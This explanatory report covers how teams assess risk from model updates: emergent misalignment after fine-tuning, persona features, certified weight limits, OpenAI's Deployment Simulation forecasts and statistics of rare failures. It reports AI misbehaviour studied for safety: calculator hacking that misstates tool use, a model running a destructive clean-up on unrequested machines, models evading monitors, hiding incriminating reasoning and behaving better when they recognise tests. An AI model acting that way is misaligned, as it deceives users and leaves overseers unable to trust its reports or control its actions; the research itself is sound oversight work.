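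*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes weakened safety training from emergent misalignment. A model with weakened safety training complies with harmful requests it would once have refused, while an emergently misaligned model can give harmful answers even to innocent questions. A team that tests a fine-tuned model only with dangerous requests may therefore miss emergent misalignment.

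### How often the shift occurs

Many fine-tunes cause no broad shift, even on bad data. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each, and compared how they completed 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one run. GPT-4o again showed the effect.

The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. Stopping training early avoided it in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't do this with GPT-4o because OpenAI's service doesn't provide intermediate versions, so they reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

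Training on reckless medical advice had a much worse effect, causing misalignment in all 12 models. Early stopping never prevented this without losing more than 10% of the trained skill. Some of this misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself, because the test sentences also deal with harm and safety.

The models that consistently gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code all had more than 200 billion weights, but smaller models can give such answers too. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

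The shift can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on just 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of misaligned responses to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

### Faults that standard questions miss

A clean result after such a repair may be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, then asked them the usual eight questions. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt made the questions look more like the coding tasks, the rate rose to 22.3%.

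They also found a problem with the original control. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational set passed the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt had a similar educational framing, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Later training on 10,000 harmless examples worked better, leaving GPT-4o with a rate of 0.41% on prompts that resembled the coding tasks, compared with zero for the original model.

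They also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code together with an instruction that made the bad behaviour look requested, a technique that can stop the behaviour from spreading. The resulting models behaved well on the standard questions, but misalignment was especially high under a system prompt that closely resembled the instructions xAI blamed for Grok's posts. The original GPT-4.1 showed no misalignment under the same prompt. A fine-tune and a new system prompt could therefore each pass when tested separately, the fine-tune with the current prompt and the new prompt with the current model, but fail when combined.

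### Scoring a weight update

A weight update can change a model's answers on many subjects because those answers depend on the same weights, whereas a change to ordinary code usually affects only the functions that use it. A small update isn't necessarily safer. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that emergent misalignment can occur even when training adjusts only one minimal adapter, a small set of weights added to the model.

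Suppose the pharmacy fine-tunes its assistant on 6,000 answers about opening hours. The team then has to reconsider every score, whereas after a code change it could update the score for wrong opening hours and keep the old one for wrong doses. It also has to judge impact by the worst answer the assistant could give on any subject.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault about opening hours has a 1 in 10 chance of happening and would cost 10,000 dollars, while a broad shift has a 1 in 200 chance and would cost 1,000,000. The expected losses are 1,000 and 5,000 dollars. The broad shift is the larger risk as long as its probability is above 1 in 1,000. The pharmacy can't determine from the experiments whether it is, because most of them used data chosen to cause the effect.

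These studies suggest that the probability of broad misalignment depends more on the content of the data than on the amount, so a few thousand checked answers about opening hours are probably much safer than the same number of unchecked answers about medicines. In Wang and colleagues' tests, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, whereas insecure code had to make up 75% of the coding set. Given Dubiński and colleagues' results with mixed data, a team shouldn't treat either figure as a safe limit.

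A small, well-described fine-tune can therefore get a low risk score, but only if the team also tests it on unrelated subjects, including some questions phrased like the training data. A few hundred questions cost little to run, so it makes sense to require them for every fine-tune, as Anthropic has promised to do for edits to Claude Code's system prompt.

### Measuring features inside the model

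If broad shifts have a common cause inside the model, a team might detect them without guessing which test questions would reveal them. A leading explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of characters during pre-training, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character that would give such answers, along with that character's other habits.

Wang and colleagues looked for these characters in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features. Each feature is a pattern that tends to appear with a particular kind of text. They worked in three steps:

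1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same questions, and find the features that became more active.
2. Strengthen each of these features in the original model to see whether it causes misalignment, and weaken it in the fine-tuned models to see whether the misalignment goes away.
3. Read the texts that activate the feature most, to work out what it represents.

The feature with the strongest effect, named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Its activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones across the datasets compared.

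Other experiments point to a shared cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking one small group of internal patterns throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking a random group of the same size left it at 27.5%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared several harmful fine-tunes and found that all of them shared three of their five most important attention heads, which pass information between words.

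But the explanation is incomplete. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same material did. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct.

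The measurements could still be useful at a release gate. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the toxic persona feature became more active when 300 of the 6,000 training examples (5%) were bad, even though the misalignment score was zero. The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the main test but had become more deceptive. However, a team can only take this measurement after training the new version, and Wang and colleagues already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for. They caution that longer and broader training may be harder to examine.

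Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This might help a team decide which questions to ask first, but predicting whether a new dataset will cause a shift in alignment at all is a different problem.

### Certified limits on weight updates

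Another approach is to restrict the update so that a chosen property must survive it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a region around the current weights in which every possible setting meets a stated requirement:

1. Choose a property and a threshold, such as at least 90% accuracy on the current task.
2. Give every weight a range that includes its present value.
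3. Calculate the worst result that any combination of weights within those ranges could produce on a set of held-out examples.
4. Widen the ranges as far as possible while the worst result still meets the threshold, and check the final region.
5. Train on any new data with any method, and move any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest permitted value.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the new training data, so it would hold even if someone had chosen that data maliciously. It is statistical, though, because the team checks only a sample of examples. For a score between 0 and 1, the worst-case result on N examples must exceed the threshold by √(ln(1/β) / 2N) to give a confidence of 1 − β. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this margin is about 0.039, so guaranteeing 90% accuracy would require a worst-case result of about 93.9% on the sample.

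Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified all the weights only in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a larger image model, they updated and certified only the final part. In their language tests, they used five existing models to turn text into lists of numbers, then certified a single layer that used those numbers to classify the text as hate speech or not. They ran similar tests on sentiment in several languages. The language models' weights never changed, and none of the certified systems generated text.

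Computing time was modest at this scale. Training the digit network on two tasks took about 43 seconds, including 13 to find the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. The restriction can also make new tasks harder to learn. In one difficult digit test, the basic method reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Using sample data from that task to choose which weights to leave free raised accuracy to 73%.

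The method is harder to apply to large models because uncertainty grows from layer to layer. If each layer multiplies its input by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, an input of 1 comes out of ten layers somewhere between 0.35 and 2.6. The method also overestimates the range of possible outputs in real networks, and the error increases with depth and width. In a deep network, the permitted ranges for early layers may become so narrow that those layers effectively can't change.

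Even a perfect calculation would cover only the chosen property, on data like the examples used to check it. A certificate that a model still refuses 95% of a set of dangerous requests wouldn't guarantee any limit on how often it gives harmful answers to innocent questions. It might not even cover the same requests in an unfamiliar format. The team also has to be able to measure a property before certifying it.

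## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour before release

To score a risk, a team needs to know how often a model will misbehave on real user requests. OpenAI estimates this by replaying real conversations through an unreleased model, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests of the method. Many of the forecasts were close, but one was off by a factor of about 21.

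### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations. The team picks users' messages at random from the current model's traffic, keeps each conversation up to that message and drops everything after it.
2. Regenerate the next reply. The candidate model, which is the one awaiting release, answers the message in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. Audit the replies. An automated system searches them for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
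4. Estimate the rates. The team adds any new faults to its list, fixes the instructions for a grader (another language model) and counts. If the grader flags 20 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.
5. Check the forecasts after release. The same graders read real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the rates.

A traditional evaluation contains only the situations that somebody thought to test. The team's list left out one mistake the pharmacy's assistant could make, which was telling a customer to stop taking a medicine. A random sample of 100,000 real conversations with the assistant would probably include some in which it could make that mistake, but the auditing system would still have to recognise the bad advice.

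The simulation covers only one new reply per conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. In early experiments, longer simulations didn't noticeably improve the estimates. But a single reply may reveal little about a chatbot that encourages someone's delusions gradually.

### The test on four GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The forecasts describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic, because the sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

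The graders looked for 20 categories of fault. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as when a model claims to have finished work it hasn't done. Sycophancy, the fault in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, isn't on the list. The closest categories are reinforcing delusional beliefs and encouraging emotional dependence.

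The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic, registered revised predictions on 20 April and first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. The revised predictions came after the release, but nobody could have adjusted them to fit the outcomes.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real conversations that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these prompts for launch decisions, but they cover only nine of the 20 categories. The second method assumes that each fault will be as common in the new model as in the previous one.

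### Predicting the direction of large changes

The simulation did best at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. Among harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. When Williams and colleagues included the categories that the challenging prompts don't cover, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

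There are only thirteen cases, and only four of them come from GPT-5.4. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where the scores couldn't show a change in either direction because no model had failed any of the prompts.

A release gate mainly needs to catch increases in misbehaviour. The simulation predicted seven of the eight increases among the 13 changes, and the challenging prompts predicted five. The simulation forecast a fall in sexual content with GPT-5.2, but it rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies.

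The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. Across 60 combinations of model and category, the two rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean an exact straight-line relationship. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a fault with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

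The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some faults are always much more common than others. In GPT-5.4, the rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000. GPT-5.2's old rates correlate with GPT-5.4's real rates almost as well as the forecasts do (about 0.87 versus about 0.88, calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone).

### The comparison with unchanged rates

Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were very accurate, and others were less accurate than assuming no change. The table gives three of each, in cases per 100,000 replies.

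| Fault | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
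| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

To combine all 20 categories, Williams and colleagues gave each forecast a penalty:

penalty = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and q is the real rate, and the penalty is lowest when the two are equal. The researchers subtracted the penalty for assuming no change from the penalty for the simulation and averaged the 20 differences. They then reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination to see how often chance would produce a result at least as good for the simulation. It did so 66% of the time (a p-value of 0.66), so the test gives no evidence that the simulation is better overall.

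The test doesn't show that the simulation is worse either. Common faults carry the most weight in the total, and fabricated facts, the fourth row of the table, counted most heavily against the simulation. OpenAI considers its grader for that category less precise than its other graders. Without that category, the total would have favoured the simulation, but excluding it after seeing the results wouldn't be fair.

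The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% figure but not this result. Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because assuming no change must work badly wherever the rate changed a lot. A team deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which categories those will be.

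The simulation also predicted misbehaviour rates more accurately than the challenging prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison figures after seeing the outcomes.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. For example, a model asked for the monthly payment on a loan might type the calculation into the browser and present the answer as something it had looked up. The answer may well be correct, but the user gets a false impression of where it came from. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, and presumably training had rewarded the use of search without checking whether the model had searched.

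Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later ran their auditing system on a simulation of that release, it found the fault even though nobody had listed it beforehand. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fault, which was common. The researchers found no other important new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so they had little else to test the audit on.

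The simulation gave a rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, well below GPT-5.2's 11.0. The actual rate was 35.2, about three times that of GPT-5.2. A team that relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people talk to the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on its own conversations. The model and the kind of conversation are then the same as in real use, so any difference in behaviour must come mainly from the simulated product. The difference between this simulation and the original forecast comes from the change in conversations.

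The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The calculator hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21 in total, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. Making the tools realistic is harder, because web search results change from week to week and a file may have changed since the original conversation. Calculator hacking depends on the browser tool, so these differences seem especially likely to affect it.

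Changes in conversations over time can still matter. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from edits to the system prompt, but it suggests using the most recent conversations available. Old conversations may be a poor guide if the new model has a tool the old one lacked. In the refund example, conversations with an assistant that couldn't issue refunds would be little help in predicting how it would use that permission.

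These comparisons also wouldn't reveal grading errors that affect the forecast and the outcome equally. The same graders measure both, so if a grader misses half of all cases in each, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than with users. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Suppose a model deceives users in 100 of every 100,000 replies when it believes a conversation is real, and in 10 when it suspects a test. An evaluation that it always recognises would give a rate of 10 per 100,000. If it suspects a test in 5% of both simulated and real conversations, the rate is 95.5 per 100,000 in each, so the forecast is right.

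Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also used one monitor to check GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another to check for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone will check or grade its work.

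| Source of the conversations | Detector classed it as a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The detector relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real traffic mostly involved people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Even if the model classes a conversation as a test when asked, it may not have been thinking about tests while it answered. The metagaming figures are better evidence of whether it was, and they differ widely between the traditional tests.

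The simulated conversations had slightly lower rates than the real ones on all three measures. A commenter on a forum post about the work, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, suggests that models start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly.

The comparison doesn't fully match a real forecast, because GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in the conversations it continued. In a real forecast, an older model wrote those replies, and a candidate model that is good enough at recognizing its own writing might detect the difference.

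### Coding agents and simulated tools

Agents are harder to simulate or run in shadow mode because each step depends on the last. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and sending network requests. If OpenAI let an unreleased model do this on live systems, the model could cause the damage the test was meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to write the responses that the tools would have given. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could draw on:

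- the original conversation, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands safely;
- a database of earlier tool calls and the responses to them;
- read-only access to network services.

To check how realistic the simulations were, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator had all four. GPT-5.4 also wrote the simulated responses, so it may have been a poor judge of its own work. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the judge was the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which picked the simulated version 42% of the time.

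OpenAI used the method to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave inside the company. The simulation showed more serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size once employees were using the model. In one case, Sol couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* credits the company for disclosing such findings.

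The agreement between forecast and outcome is good evidence that the method can work for agents, although the card doesn't include enough figures to calculate the forecast error. The results also come from use by OpenAI's own staff, and the company cautions that outside users may give the model quite different work.

### Reliance on the model's reasoning

Several of the graders need to read a model's reasoning because its answer alone may not reveal an intention to deceive. A model that stopped writing down such intentions would get a lower forecast of misbehaviour without behaving any better. The check after release wouldn't catch the mistake, because it uses the same graders.

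METR (2026), which independently evaluates AI models, wrote after examining GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they could have learned to evade detection. It thought conventional tests before release couldn't rule this out, because outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to do that.

This concern became more pressing with the next major model, Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to.

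Astra also did better in other tests of whether it respects security restrictions, so some of the improvement is probably real, though the drop in flags doesn't show how much. OpenAI's researchers warn that misaligned models might lead them to false conclusions about how well they can monitor a model. Transformer reports that at least one OpenAI researcher, Marcus Williams, thinks this is happening.

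### Forecasts from public conversations

OpenAI's conversation data is private, so outsiders can't repeat its main test. Williams and colleagues instead tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without their names. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

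The forecasts were less accurate than those for recent ChatGPT conversations, off by an average factor of 2.44 rather than 1.75, but they were still useful. They identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and real rates. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in real use, although WildChat's conversations predate that fault. Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely connected with agents as for the rest. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

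Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for deception and similar faults rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but it roughly tripled for answers that conceal uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging every answer. For the 11 models that had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, their ranking was almost identical to Petri's. They acknowledge that their judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using a second judge barely changed the order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

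### Checking forecasts from one release to the next

OpenAI has changed the simulation often, which makes its record hard to assess. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* called the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases in some estimates. By July, the GPT-5.6 card described it as more thoroughly validated. But OpenAI had altered the simulation so much in between that it couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened, so it skipped the fifth step for GPT-5.5. It promised to make this check a priority in future.

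The GPT-5.6 card includes a partial check that a team can run before release. OpenAI simulated the old model on that model's own conversations and compared the result with its known rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misalignment. This check measures how realistic the simulated environment is, but not how the new model's users will behave.

OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and considered this acceptable because the rate was still low. The simulation contained no calculator hacking. After the miss with GPT-5.4, that result needs confirmation from real use.

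### A release decision with a twentyfold error

The harm a fault does determines whether a forecasting error as large as the one for calculator hacking matters. Suppose a chat service produces 10 million replies a day. Its team forecasts a fault at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, or 170 a day, but the true rate is 35.2, or 3,520 a day. Apart from this fault, the new model is worth 1,000 dollars a day more than the old one, so the team will release it if they expect the fault to do less than 1,000 dollars of harm a day. All figures except the two rates are invented.

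| Harm per case | Expected daily harm at the forecast rate | Expected daily harm at the true rate | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 17 dollars | 352 dollars | Release, as the forecast suggests |
| 1 dollar | 170 dollars | 3,520 dollars | Hold, although the forecast suggests release |
| 100 dollars | 17,000 dollars | 352,000 dollars | Hold, as the forecast suggests |

The error changes the decision only if each case causes between about $0.28 and $5.88 of harm. The team can check whether an error could change the decision, without knowing the true rate, by multiplying the forecast by the largest error it has seen so far. OpenAI also worries about overestimates, because a large predicted increase may be an artefact of the simulation and delay a good release.

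In the middle case, a staged rollout would settle the question with little harm. If the team released the model to 1% of traffic, it would get 100,000 replies on the first day and could run the same grader on them. The team would expect about two cases but find about 35, which would do 35 dollars' worth of harm.

At 100 dollars per case, the team could release the model only if the fault occurred less than once in a million replies. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000, so even a forecast of zero wouldn't justify the release.

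## Failures too rare to appear in tests

A model can pass every test and still fail in use, because a test covers only a sample of what users will ask. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, and a team tries n prompts drawn independently from the traffic its users will send. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, the team can set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

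(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes 1,000 test prompts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower than this bound, or even zero.

Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a small trial suffers a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and all keep their hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the protective treatment has brought the rate below 31%. Seven patients are enough only because hearing damage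 is common without the protective treatment.

A failure that happens once in a million conversations will happen about ten times a day on a service that handles 10 million conversations daily. The table shows how little we can learn about such a failure from a test that finds no failures.

| Conversations tested | Chance of seeing the failure at least once | Upper bound if the test is clean | Daily failures the bound still allows |
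|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.003% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 0.0001% | 10 |

A trial release to 100,000 conversations would miss this failure nine times out of ten. At Commey's estimate of 10 to 50 dollars per thousand items, a language model could grade three million conversations for 30,000 to 150,000 dollars, which a large developer can afford. But if the grader wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, people would have to pick out roughly three real failures from about 3,000 false alarms.

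### The limits of reliability testing

Aircraft engineers met this limit decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. A team testing 10,000 copies at once should still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

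Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

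The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But a team can't assume independence, and checking it means watching for joint failures, which takes as long as testing one extremely reliable system. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

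Butler and Finelli's argument allows that a system may be extremely reliable even if testing cannot prove it. They also make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and run quickly in tests. Testing would take about 16 months for a system that handles one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to test each one. Language models have a similar advantage because a developer can run millions of stored prompts in parallel.

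Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing lets a team simulate very long periods of use, but the team's confidence then depends on whether the test setup is realistic and whether its method of judging outputs is correct.

Their original article, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the question through an observer's beliefs. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

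t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the formula gives one half, so the system has an even chance of lasting as long again. The same formula works approximately for conversations. After 100,000 conversations without a failure, the observer should expect about a 1% chance that the next 10 million will also have none.

An observer who already has good reasons to trust the system can claim more reliability than the test alone supports, but most of that confidence comes from those earlier reasons. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a 50% chance that it will run for a million hours without failing must essentially have believed that claim before the test.

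They also show why a good record is limited evidence about the next release. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). CrowdStrike's four earlier successes would give the fifth release a five in six chance of success, and only if it resembled the others. Even a small fix can introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the changed software for a long time without a failure, which is hard to do with a product that changes every week.

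### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A language model's answers are partly random, so it may refuse the same dangerous question 9,999 times and answer it the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled answer shows a particular bad behaviour. Even when every query in a test gets a safe answer, some were more likely than others to get a bad one, and a pass or fail result doesn't record that difference.

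Jones and colleagues use the riskiest queries in a small test to predict the riskiest ones in a much larger deployment:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, ln(1/n) = aQ(n) + b, where Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, and a and b are constants.
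4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of data, the top end of the distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution, which produces this line.

The line means that the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. Developers can therefore use a test of 1,000 queries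 to predict that a query in a larger set will fail fairly often, even though the test probably produced no bad answers.

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested four versions of Claude. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the query counts and models they tried, that figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been enormous, although many involved probabilities too small to matter. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

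Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate without sampling any answers. A smaller experiment came closer to real use by sampling at least 100 answers to each query and checking them for a telltale word. Its average error was a factor of only 1.5.

Jones and colleagues ran another experiment that is closer to the problem of prompt edits. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for different jobs and personalities, then gave the model multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make changes that would temporarily shut it down. They used a small test to forecast how likely the misaligned answer would be under the worst system prompt. On questions where no prompt in the small test had made that answer more likely than not, the forecast probabilities were off by 0.14 on average. A developer could use this method to judge how an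 assistant might behave under its customers' prompts, though a choice between two written options may not predict well what a model does with real tools.

The method can estimate failure rates below the 3/n bound because it measures more than passes and failures, and because it assumes that the straight-line pattern among the top ten queries continues. The tests checked this assumption over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. For a service that goes from 1,000 test queries to billions in use, the pattern would have to hold about a thousand times further than anyone has confirmed.

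### Estimating rare answers with an unsafe model

To measure an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by plain sampling, a team needs tens of thousands of answers to a single query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this cost with importance sampling. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which bad answers are common, and then correct for having done so:

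estimate = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

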